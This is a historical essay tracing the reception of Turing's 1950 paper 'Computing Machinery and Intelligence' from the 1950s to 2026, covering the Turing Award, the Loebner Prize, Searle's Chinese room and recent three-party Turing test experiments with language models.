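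At a conference in Brighton in 1959, Andrew Booth, who had co-written the 1953 textbook that described learning programs, asked why recognition had taken so long. He answered that the first computers were used almost entirely by the people who had built them, who knew how their own machine worked and did not need Turing's theorem about one machine imitating another. Later users wanted to solve scientific problems without learning what was inside the computer, so they needed programs to translate their instructions. Booth regarded all such programs as consequences of the theorem.

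Daylight's explanation also suits the 1950 paper. McCarthy and Newell had little use for an argument in favour of programming a computer to think until 1954 or 1955, when they had computers and wanted to do it. The comparison is not exact, because the 1936 paper was difficult mathematics, which could excuse a programmer for giving up on it. Almost anyone could read the paper in *Mind*, so difficulty does not excuse a student of thinking machines for missing it. Daylight also warned that nobody had yet traced Turing's influence on AI as he had traced it in programming.

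Historians disagree about whether people in computing neglected the 1950 paper. Mark Priestley, a historian of programming, wrote that it was "widely cited" after 1950 and that it made people see the computer as a universal machine. Daylight (2013), in *Difficulties of Writing About Turing's Legacy*, objects that this gives the unfounded impression that most people in computing knew Turing's work, and argues that historians should name the particular people who did. Priestley himself names three people as having understood the practical meaning of universality in the early 1950s: Wilkes, Oettinger and Dietrich Prinz, who wrote a chess program in Manchester. All three were working in England when they learned of it. Daylight does not think everyone ignored the 1950 paper, since he includes it in a list of six works that carried ideas from logic into computing.

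For most of the founders, the neglect looks ordinary, and it seems strange mainly because the paper later became so famous. It also did not last long, since McCarthy went to IBM less than five years after the paper appeared, whereas Turing's 1936 paper took about twenty years to become well known among programmers. McCarthy's case is still odd, because he worked beside Shannon on closely related questions yet remembered reaching the idea alone.

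A later episode makes this easier to believe. By 1960 McCarthy had written a paper that related Turing's universal machine to LISP, the programming language he had designed for AI. He defined a function, *eval*, that could take any LISP program and compute its result, much as the universal machine reads another machine's rules from its tape. McCarthy meant *eval* as theory, but his student Steve Russell insisted on programming it, which gave LISP a working interpreter, a program that runs other programs directly. McCarthy knew Turing's 1936 result well enough to build on it, yet he had not seen that *eval* was itself a program someone could run.

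## How the paper became a founding text, 1956 to the 1970s

In January 1956, James Newman, who wrote about mathematics for general readers, included Turing's paper in his four-volume anthology *The World of Mathematics*. He put it between von Neumann's Hixon Symposium lecture and Shannon's article on a chess-playing machine.

Newman also changed the title to "Can a Machine Think?" without telling his readers. The New Atlantis considers this an early sign of the confusion over what Turing had said. The complaint has some merit, since Turing had wanted to replace almost the same question with the imitation game. But just before answering the nine objections, he had admitted that "we cannot altogether abandon the original form of the problem", and he called his 1951 radio talk "Can Digital Computers Think?" Newman's title therefore misrepresents the opening of the paper but suits the long discussion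 of objections.

The anthology came out too late to lead the American founders to work with computers, because McCarthy had already learned to program and Newell and Simon had designed the Logic Theorist. But the reprint could still reach people who entered the field later.

### Minsky's use of Turing's replies

The first good evidence that Minsky had read the paper is his *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), which surveyed the young field under five headings: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Minsky cited Turing and wrote that he had discussed these matters with "almost every one of the cited authors", though presumably not with Turing, who had died in 1954.

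Minsky argued that a programmer cannot take all the credit for what a program does if it turns out to contain structures that the programmer neither expected nor recognises. Samuel's checkers program, which learned to play better than its author, is a good example. Minsky then referred his readers to Turing for "a very knowledgeable discussion of such matters".

The New Atlantis complains that Minsky quoted nothing specific and merely appealed to Turing's authority. This is a little harsh, since Minsky described his survey as highly compressed and Turing had discussed the matter at length in his reply to Lady Lovelace. Minsky could have learned about the imitation game from the preface to *Automata Studies*, but here he was recommending a different part of Turing's paper, which suggests that he had read it. The reference does not show whether he had done so before 1956.

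In a filmed recollection, Minsky said that an earlier version of the survey had circulated from Lincoln Laboratory, an MIT research centre, but never appeared in a journal. He thought the 1961 version established the field as "pretty serious because it had 300 references". He also compiled a bibliography of AI, indexed by subject. A long list of earlier work makes a new field look more respectable, and Turing's paper was now part of that work.

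Minsky endorsed the paper more strongly in 1967, in his textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*. He called it brilliant and declined to repeat its arguments, which he thought satisfactorily refuted many objections to intelligent machines.

The founders of AI had little use for Turing's replies to objections in 1955, but by the 1960s they had critics to answer. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem proves that minds are not machines, a version of the mathematical objection to which Turing had replied. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy in a report for RAND. Minsky could refer doubters to Turing's replies and continue his own work.

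### *Computers and Thought*

Students had trouble finding early AI research because it was scattered across conference volumes and engineering, psychology and business journals. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman of the University of California at Berkeley, both former graduate students at Carnegie, collected some of this work in *Computers and Thought*. According to History of Information's *Feigenbaum & Feldman Issue "Computers and Thought"*, the book was the first AI anthology and became a textbook because there was no other. Publishers brought out translations in Russian, Japanese, Polish and Spanish.

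An anthology matters more in a new field than in an established one. Someone who wanted to learn AI in 1963 was likely to start with the papers Feigenbaum and Feldman had picked, while a physics student could choose among dozens of textbooks, and no single editor decided which works were classics.

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman opened their 1963 collection, *Computers and Thought*, with Turing's paper. It begins on page 11, after their introductions, under its original title. The next papers cover chess (by Newell, Shaw and Simon), checkers (by Samuel), the Logic Theorist, and proving geometry theorems. Minsky's survey and bibliography are at the back.

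The choice is surprising because the editors wanted results, not speculation, and they pointed out that the paper had appeared five years before anyone had concrete results. They also thought that Turing's test had flaws but that nobody had proposed a better one, even though Shannon and McCarthy had asked for a better definition of thinking seven years earlier, in 1956.

Their own answer to whether computers can think was that it depends on what one means by thinking. Creative Computing, a hobbyist magazine, adapted their introduction for its readers in 1977. In this version, the answer is no if thinking is by definition something only humans do, since anything similar in a machine would then need another name. Turing had wanted to avoid this kind of dispute over a word.

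Creative Computing mixed in material from another article in the anthology, in which Paul Armer of RAND proposed comparing people and machines on many separate scales. Armer could answer the objection that a brain is alive and a machine is not by treating being alive as one more scale, on which the two stand at different points. He also compared intelligent machines to aeroplanes, as Oettinger had in 1955, and the magazine added that people flew only once they had some understanding of lift.

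Armer's scales improve on the imitation game in one way, since they can measure skill at a single task. A checkers program that beats its author plays checkers well, but it would fail the imitation game as soon as the interrogator asked about anything else. The anthology therefore honoured Turing while also offering a measure better suited to the programs people were writing.

The order of the book may have misled readers into assuming that Turing's proposal led to the programs described after it. A student who started at the front would read his proposal to program a computer to think, then a series of papers by people who had programmed computers to do things that seemed to require thought. The editors never claimed that one led to the other, and their remark about the five years even suggests a gap. The programs themselves also contain little evidence of a connection.

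### From the imitation game to the Turing test

Turing himself used the word "test" in his reply to Jefferson, where he supposed that the professor would be willing to accept the imitation game "as a test". Other people added his name, as Shannon and McCarthy did in 1956 when they wrote of "the Turing definition of thinking". Feigenbaum and Feldman evaluated his proposal as a test in 1963.

We can't easily date when "Turing's test" became a name, because anyone discussing the paper might use those words simply to mean the test that Turing proposed. "The Turing test" is easier to recognise as a name, and an early and prominent example is in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the novel that Arthur C. Clarke published in 1968 alongside Stanley Kubrick's film, on which Minsky was an adviser. Clarke wrote that HAL, the computer that runs the spaceship, "could pass the Turing test with ease". He explained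 the test first, so he evidently did not expect his readers to know it. Someone may well have used the phrase in print before him.

Clarke's explanation goes further than Turing's paper, which dates from 1950 and did not settle whether a machine could think. Clarke wrote that Turing had settled the question for machines like HAL in the 1940s. Clarke held that a machine was thinking, by any sensible definition, if people could talk with it at length and not tell its replies from a man's. He added that it made no difference whether they used a typewriter or a microphone, but Turing had ruled out voices in his test.

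Philosophers kept Turing's own name for the test, "the imitation game", for longer. Keith Gunderson called his 1964 critique in *Mind* "The Imitation Game", and Richard Purtill called his "Beating the Imitation Game" in 1971. By 1976 James Moor was using the newer name in an article titled "An Analysis of the Turing Test". In AI, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford published an article in 1972 on "Turing-like indistinguishability tests". They had programmed a computer to talk like a paranoid patient, and psychiatrists who read interview transcripts could tell the program from real patients only about as well as if they had guessed. Colby was using the test to check a model of an illness, so he did not need to claim that the program could think.

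The change of name from "imitation game" to "Turing test" led people to expect a pass or a fail rather than a better or worse performance. This made it easy to read Turing's forecast of 30 per cent as a pass mark.

The name also let people discuss the idea without reading the paper. The New Atlantis remarks that thousands of people who have never seen the paper remember the test clearly. That is surely right, so a later mention of the Turing test does not by itself show that someone had read Turing.

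The magazine then goes too far by arguing that researchers who cite a program's surprising behaviour as a sign of thought are unknowingly appealing to the test, and so are Turing's followers even if they have never read him. Turing discussed surprise in his reply to Lovelace, not as part of the game, and a chess player can be surprised by a machine's move without mistaking the machine for a person. If everyone impressed by an unexpected result counts as influenced by Turing, no evidence could show that someone was not.

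### The Turing Award

The highest honour in computing was also named after Turing. In *Why Did Computer Science Make a Hero Out of Turing?*, Bullynck, Daylight and De Mol (2015) used the records of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for people who work with computers, to trace how this happened.

In the 1950s three influential figures, John Carr, Saul Gorn and Alan Perlis, wanted to connect programming with modern logic. One of their main sources was a 1952 textbook by the logician Stephen Kleene, which presented Turing's 1936 paper in a revised form. In 1954 Carr urged programmers to think about generating whole systems of programs and about algorithms that produce other algorithms. By the end of the decade he and Gorn were using Turing's universal machine to explain why it makes no difference in principle whether engineers build an operation into the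 circuits or programmers supply it in code.

Programmers had already been doing this without the theory. According to Bullynck and his co-authors, Turing's work gave them a way to describe what they had achieved and made programming look like a science.

In August 1965 the ACM's programme committee proposed an annual national lecture named after "Allen M. Turing". A year later Lewis Clapp, who chaired the awards committee, wrote that an awards programme would suit the association because "it enhances its own image as a professional society". He suggested naming the award after an early luminary of the field, such as "The Von Neuman Award" or "The Turing Award". The ACM's papers misspelled both men's names, and Turing was not yet the obvious choice. Perlis received the first award in 1966.

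Bullynck, Daylight and De Mol can only speculate about why Carr, Gorn and Perlis chose Turing rather than von Neumann. They suggest that people associated von Neumann with hardware, and that his conservative Cold War politics may have put off the three, who were more liberal. Emil Post, an American logician who had described a similar machine in 1936, was another possible choice. Their claim that Turing still had only a slight reputation among computer people at large is better supported.

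They compare Turing with the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. In the early nineteenth century, the Prussian minister Wilhelm von Humboldt wanted to make mathematics a university subject in its own right and needed a German hero for it. Later Felix Klein presented Gauss as a man whose practical work grew out of his theory, which suited Klein's plans for the mathematics department he was building at Göttingen. French mathematicians after the Second World War admired Gauss for his abstraction, and others rediscovered him as a great calculator once computers arrived. Each group emphasized the side of Gauss that suited its purposes. The comparison doesn't diminish either man's achievements, but it helps to explain why later generations gave them credit for so much.

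Haigh had reached a similar conclusion in his column on Turing in Communications of the ACM, where he distinguished the origins of computer science from those of the computer. Engineers could build computers without Turing's abstract machine, which has since become computer scientists' main model of computation.

### Does the argument apply to the 1950 paper?

This history is mostly about Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers rather than "Computing Machinery and Intelligence." An anthropology blog's introduction to the debate (CASTAC, 2015) listed the questions as whether Turing invented the modern computer, started computer science or was responsible for the stored-program concept, and did not include machine intelligence. Bullynck and his co-authors mention Turing's thinking machines only in passing, and Carr and Gorn valued his universal machine for what they could learn from it about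 programming.

The Turing Award cannot have made the 1950 paper a founding text of AI, because Minsky had recommended the paper in 1961 and Feigenbaum and Feldman had put it at the front of their anthology three years before Perlis received the first award. The award probably brought the paper more readers, since it made Turing's name familiar to people who knew nothing of his work. His fame outside computing grew from the 1970s, as the British government began to disclose his wartime work.

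The one link between the award and the *Mind* paper is Anthony Oettinger. He was the ACM's vice president in 1965, and he and the programme committee proposed the Turing lecture. He had read and enjoyed the paper as a student in Cambridge fourteen years earlier. Bullynck, Daylight and De Mol add that he had known Turing personally, though his letters from Cambridge suggest that the two had hardly talked. Oettinger may therefore have had the 1950 paper in mind as much as the 1936 one. This is a guess, because his reasons are not in the ACM records that the three historians quote, but it is reason enough to doubt that the association chose Turing only for the universal machine.

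The general idea that a discipline picks its founders afterwards does seem to hold for AI. Its researchers were promising something that many people thought impossible or absurd, and Turing, a mathematician of undoubted ability, had promised it first. The New Atlantis argues that AI researchers have used his name for prestige ever since, invoking the paper when they want dignity and dismissing it when someone asks why no machine has passed the test. This hostile account overlooks Minsky's reliance on particular arguments in the paper, but it is easy to see why a young field would want Turing at the start of its history. The record lacks a document, like Clapp's memorandum, in which someone in AI openly discusses the advantages of having such a founder.

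The two papers also deserve credit for different things. In 1936 Turing was solving a problem in logic, and readers had to reinterpret his machine before it became a theory of computers. In 1950 he wrote about programming real computers to think, which the American founders later set out to do, so they could find their own aim in the paper without reinterpreting it. There is a strong case that Turing was the first to state the aim of AI in print, but the reprints and the award cannot show that his paper started American research on it.

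Minsky received the Turing Award in 1969 and McCarthy in 1971, and Newell and Simon followed a few years later. In the 1980s, McCarthy and Newell wrote the recollections that historians now rely on. Both had held the award for years by then, but neither remembered Turing as his inspiration.

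## The paper's influence from the 1980s to 2026

Turing's paper proposed a game for judging machines and a plan for teaching them. After 1980 people argued mainly about the game, but they took new interest in the plan when computers that had learned from examples began to win the game.

### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle argued that a machine could pass the Turing test without understanding anything. He imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside send in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to send back answers that convince them he speaks the language, though he does not understand a word. Searle thought a computer running a program was in the same position. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review of comparisons between brains and artificial neural networks, concludes from Searle's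 argument that the test observes behaviour and does not measure understanding.

Turing told Jefferson that, on a strict view, nobody could be sure a machine thinks without being the machine. Searle puts himself in the machine's place and finds no understanding there, but he takes the place of only part of it. He follows a book of rules, like the human computer in Turing's paper, whereas a digital computer also has a store that contains the rules. Critics therefore reply that if anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the whole system, including the rulebook. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese.

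In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) reply more modestly that the objection underestimates how much competence fluent conversation requires. That is a good reason to test a machine's abilities by talking to it, even if Searle is right about understanding.

### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner established an annual contest based on Turing's test in 1990, according to *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025). It ran from 1991 to 2019. The best chatbot each year won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. A chatbot that fooled half the judges in a three-player game would have won a silver medal and $25,000. *A Rigorous Turing Test* reports that none did, in games lasting 5 to 25 minutes. The gold medal, worth $100,000, required a robot body as well.

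Many of the chatbots relied on replies their programmers had written in advance. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) lists the usual complaints that the contest rewarded deception more than intelligence, that its judges were untrained and decided quickly, and that it encouraged gimmicks in the style of ELIZA. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. It picked out key words in what a person typed and answered with stock phrases.

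In March 1995 Minsky publicly urged Loebner to revoke his "stupid prize" and spare everyone "this obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign", and offered $100 to anyone who could get Loebner to do it. He was attacking the contest rather than Turing's paper, which he had called brilliant in 1967. In a 2013 interview that Gonçalves quotes, Minsky called the test "a joke, sort of" and said Turing had meant it as one way to evaluate a machine, never as the way to decide whether it was really intelligent.

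The contest also seems to have changed Dennett's mind. In 1984 he thought the test was "plenty strong enough" as a test of thinking. By 1997, after his experience with the contest, he complained that it required "too much Disney and not enough science".

Much of the trouble came from the bronze medal, which the organisers awarded every year, however poor the best program was. Because the programs were weak and the conversations short, tricks were the easiest way to win it. The test for the silver medal was closer to Turing's proposal, and no trick was good enough to win that medal in almost three decades.

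At a different contest, held in 2014 for the 60th anniversary of Turing's death, the organisers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. They had treated Turing's forecast of 30 per cent as a pass mark. The chatbot also pretended to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its mistakes.

### Did the test mislead researchers?

In 1995 Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in "Turing Test Considered Harmful" that passing the test was not a sensible goal for AI. By Gonçalves's account, they had tried to take Turing's experiment seriously and found no scientific substance in it. A year later Blay Whitby accepted that Turing's proposal had inspired research in the early 1950s, but thought it had soon become a distraction. The test measures how people react to a machine's performance, and Whitby did not think that was a problem for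 AI researchers to solve.

Hayes and Ford were right that a machine can be intelligent without seeming human. Samuel's checkers program did something useful but could not have held a conversation. However, there is little evidence that many researchers ever tried to pass the test. Feigenbaum and Feldman called it the best anyone had proposed, but they filled their anthology with programs that could not have attempted it. The test may well have done real harm by giving the public a false idea of what AI researchers were doing, but it is hard to find research that it misdirected.

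The same evidence counts against Whitby's concession. The imitation game had some influence on Oettinger's shopping program, but he wrote that program in England, and the game had no clear influence on the early American programs.

Gonçalves defends the test as a shared goal for the whole field. He argues that "the Turing definition of thinking" gains ground whenever someone automates a task that once required human intelligence. This argument fits the founders' definition of the AI problem better than it fits the imitation game, which a machine cannot win by doing one task well.

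Whitby's description of what the test measures is fair, and for two decades sociologists have used imitation games to find out whether an outsider can pass as a member of a group. In one set of games, even second-generation Finnish Somalis found it hard to pass as majority Finns. These games are closer than most contests between chatbots to Turing's opening example of a man who pretends to be a woman.

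### Language models play the game

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce language from statistical patterns in enormous amounts of text. Developers then use rewards to adjust the models' behaviour. In 2023 more than 1.5 million people played an online game in which they chatted for two minutes with either another person or a language model. According to *Who are you?* (2026), players identified their partner correctly 68 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent of the time when the partner was a bot. However, some people pretended to be bots, and each player saw only one partner, so could not compare a machine with a person directly.

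Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, gave their interrogators that comparison. They first released their results in 2025 as "Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test". *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a longer follow-up experiment.

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program in two side-by-side windows, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. Jones and Bergen instructed all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also gave some of the models the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They included ELIZA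 to check that interrogators could recognise a weak program.

Across 1,023 games, interrogators picked each program as the human this often:

| Program | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with the persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
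| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

An interrogator who guesses at random mistakes the program for the person half the time. Jones and Bergen therefore counted a program as passing if interrogators did no better than chance at telling it from the person. Both models passed when given the persona, and interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the person in almost three games out of four.

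Rahimov and colleagues think a result like this means the experiment was faulty, because a machine should not be able to seem more human than people do. Jones and Bergen answer convincingly that an interrogator compares each witness with their own idea of what people and machines are like, and a program can match that idea of a person better than a particular student does. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they did not think an AI would be so rude.

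Interrogators also did well when they judged a witness to be human because it did not know something. Turing had foreseen a version of this problem when he suggested that a machine should make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. He expected interrogators to ask about sums, chess and poetry, but only 12 per cent of the games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Most interrogators made small talk. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, so the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

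### How close the experiment came to Turing's

Jones and Bergen kept Turing's three players, typed messages and ordinary interrogators. They took their five-minute limit from his forecast, though he set no time limit for the game itself. They left out the game between a man and a woman, which on Copeland's reading sets the score a machine has to match.

For *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Sharon Temtsin and colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand ran both games with no time limit. Interrogators told the man from the woman in 16 of 37 games, so the men fooled them 57 per cent of the time. If men did equally well in Jones and Bergen's San Diego study, GPT-4.5 with its persona would pass easily and LLaMa would come within a point of passing. The comparison is rough, because the two teams used different players and rules, and 37 games are too few to show that 57 per cent differs from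 chance. Still, it suggests that Jones and Bergen would have reached a similar verdict using Turing's own scoring method.

Turing's forecast was much easier to meet, since a program has to fool interrogators in only 30 per cent of games. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did this overall even without the persona, so the forecast came true about a quarter of a century late. But ELIZA came close, with 27 per cent among the online participants, which is a good reason not to use the forecast as a pass mark.

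### Disputes and replications

Temtsin and colleagues got nearly the opposite result when they tested the language model GPT-4-Turbo, which interrogators identified in 36 of 37 games. The interrogators took a median of about 12 minutes, and the researchers suggest that shorter time limits may explain why other models had passed.

Jones and Bergen's own figures give this explanation little support, since they found no significant link between the length of a game and whether the interrogator was right. They tested it directly by running 396 games of 15 minutes each with 205 new participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. LLaMa's figure had been 65 per cent with online participants in the shorter games, so the extra time may have helped interrogators a little,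 but not enough to beat chance.

The choice of model and instructions explains the disagreement better. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, instructed to write formally but make frequent grammatical mistakes. Without a persona, the related GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA in San Diego. The New Zealand result is good evidence that GPT-4-Turbo fails with these instructions, but weak evidence about later models.

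Rahimov and colleagues also objected that participants in the San Diego experiment switched between the roles of interrogator and witness, received no bonus for a correct answer and did not have to show that they had understood the rules. They ran their own games with a quiz and a bonus. Participants recognised a model with a human persona as a machine in 18 of 41 games when they talked only to it for two minutes, and in 22 of 31 when they could compare it with a person for five minutes.

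The design of a test therefore matters a great deal, although Rahimov and colleagues changed several things at once and cannot say which made the difference. Their stricter test detected Llama 3.2 1B, a model about one four-hundredth the size of the one Jones and Bergen used, but this does not show whether it would detect a large model.

Segersven and Henttonen came closer to answering that question in May 2026, with ChatGPT 5.2 and 36 Finnish participants. They expected the model to fail, because it had probably learned from much less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written language. They had the model write its own instructions for playing the part, so its success would depend less on a researcher's skill. The games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

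Judges did worst when they relied on language. Many took slang or loose grammar as a sign of a human, but the model could produce both. Questions about the known weaknesses of language models worked better. The experiment had only 36 games, too few to reliably detect a moderate ability to spot the machine. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the result is compatible with judges being right about two times in three.

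Voices make the game harder for machines. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations. Human judges classified dialogues correctly 73 per cent of the time overall, and 84 per cent when a person was talking to a machine. Turing had excluded voices from the game, so this result does not affect the typed version.

These experiments leave little doubt that a good language model with suitable instructions can pass for a person in a typed conversation with a non-expert. Nobody has yet shown that one can fool experienced interrogators who have a strong reason to catch it. Turing did not ask for this, since he wanted interrogators who were not experts on machines.

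### The 75th anniversary

On 2 October 2025 the Royal Society in London held a meeting to mark the paper's 75th anniversary. According to *Celebrating the 75th Anniversary of the Turing Test*, a position paper based on the meeting, one of the sponsors was the ACM, which gives the Turing Award. The New World's *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* describes the speakers as "fairly unanimous" that the test was pretty meaningless and always had been.

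Their main reason was that people are too easy to fool. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who hosted the meeting, said Turing had "overestimated the intelligence of human beings". The computing pioneer Alan Kay recalled how shocked Weizenbaum had been at people's reactions to ELIZA, and suggested that papers should have a half-life, and that the half-life of Turing's should be fairly short. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that language models arguably pass the test, but called them "deeply flawed imitators", as Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reports.

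ELIZA is a weaker argument against the test than the speakers supposed. Some people who used it alone treated it as a real therapist, but they were not testing it and had no human to compare it with. Jones and Bergen's interrogators were testing it against a human, and they identified ELIZA as the machine in 77 per cent of the five-minute games and 83 per cent of the longer ones. Turing's three-player game therefore gives some protection against the gullibility that worried the speakers. A model can also win by seeming ignorant, which is a better reason to doubt that the test still measures intelligence.

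Sarah Dillon, a professor of English at Cambridge, objected to how people had read the paper. She counted seven imitation games in it and warned that Turing "was kidding quite a lot of the time". University of Cambridge's *Prof Sarah Dillon takes part in Royal Society event* reports that the French sociologist Bruno Latour called Turing's paper the "most bizarre, kitschy, baroque text ever submitted to a scholarly journal". Gandy remembered Turing giggling over the paper, which supports Dillon, but Turing could enjoy himself and still mean his main claims, several of which he repeated in a lecture and on the radio.

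Dillon also argued that language models make the test irrelevant because they only predict the next item in a sequence. This argument descends from Shannon and McCarthy's complaint that a definition of thinking should take account of how a machine arrives at its answers. But we can infer very little from the task of predicting what someone will write next about what a machine must work out to do it well, whereas we know that a machine that looks up stored replies does nothing else.

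Experts in several fields reached a similar conclusion at a second anniversary conference, held at King's College, Cambridge, where Turing had been a student and Fellow. King's E-Lab's *Imitation and Intelligence* reports that they made it "abundantly clear" that the original test was outdated and limiting.

Turing had also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. In 2025 the speakers at the Royal Society were still disputing that machines think. Machines had begun to win the imitation game by then, but that alone had not led people to agree that machines think. His prediction about public opinion therefore stayed wrong for longer than his prediction about the game.

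### The learning machine

The last section of Turing's paper, which proposes teaching a machine instead of writing its whole program by hand, has held up better than his test. The later history of the imitation game supports this proposal. For almost three decades, programmers entered the Loebner contest with programs whose replies they had largely written in advance, and none won the silver medal. The programs that finally passed for human had learned to converse from examples.

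Present training also resembles Turing's plan in that language models, like his child machine, get most of their teaching through a channel other than reward. They learn most of what they know from text, and developers then use rewards to shape how the models use that knowledge and to make them follow instructions. Turing wanted the opposite order, starting with rewards and doing most of the teaching in language afterwards.

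Turing's guess about storage was also respectable. LLaMa-3.1-405B contains 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, a common format, they take up about 6.5 × 10¹² digits, or 6,500 times the 10⁹ he thought sufficient. But the small model that Rahimov and colleagues tested needs only about twenty times his figure. In five-minute games where people compared it with a human, they identified it 71 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate he forecast. Thirty-one games are not many, but they suggest that he was much closer than people could have expected in 1950.

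Other parts of the plan seem further from what happened. Turing hoped that teaching a machine would take about as much work as teaching a child, but a language model learns from far more text than any child could read or hear. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) accepts that current systems learn from experience and can pass the test, but points out that Turing had imagined machines raised like children and modelled on the development of the human cortex, which uses little energy. Such machines would have learned naturally to deceive an observer, whereas GPT-4.5 needed someone to describe a suitable character for it and did only half as well without one.

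The success of language models vindicates Turing's general claim that a machine could acquire most of its abilities by learning, but not the child machine as he described it, because nobody has produced one of these models by raising a machine with a child's experience and amount of teaching.

It is much harder to show that modern researchers got the idea from him. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who did more than anyone to develop reinforcement learning (training a machine by reward), write in the preface to their textbook that they started in 1979 by exploring A. Harry Klopf's theory that nerve cells might themselves seek rewards. The book's history chapter mentions Turing's early work on reward and punishment, but this work is from his unpublished 1948 report, not the paper in *Mind*. Barto and Sutton also credit Samuel's checkers program with the first use of one of their central ideas,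 learning from the difference between one prediction and the next, and they trace Samuel's inspiration to Shannon's article on chess.

In March 2025 the ACM gave Barto and Sutton the Turing Award for 2024. The ACM noted in its announcement that Turing had proposed learning from rewards and punishments in 1950, but it said that observations from psychology had motivated the two winners. This is a small example of how a field credits a predecessor for having an idea first, even though the people who made it work started from something else.

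The artificial neural networks inside language models have a separate origin in the work of McCulloch and Pitts. Clark and Farley, who were the first to train such networks on a computer, did not know of Turing's 1948 report.

Turing may still have had some influence indirectly. Gonçalves finds no mention of machine learning in Turing's work before his dispute with Hartree in November 1946. Wiener met Turing in the spring of 1947, and the following year he argued in *Cybernetics* that machines could learn, in a discussion that drew on Turing's 1936 paper. An American could therefore have read about learning machines in a famous book two years before *Mind* published Turing's plan. Wiener may have picked up part of the idea from Turing, but he already had his own reasons to believe it, because a machine that corrects itself by feedback is close to one that learns.

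Citation counts would not settle whether Turing's paper led to a particular method, because they treat all citations the same. Articles about chatbots usually cite the 1950 paper for the test, while a researcher who took up the child machine would cite it for a different reason. A researcher's own statement, or notes from the time, showing that a method began with a reading of Turing's last section would be better evidence. In their account of their own work, Barto and Sutton credit Klopf instead.
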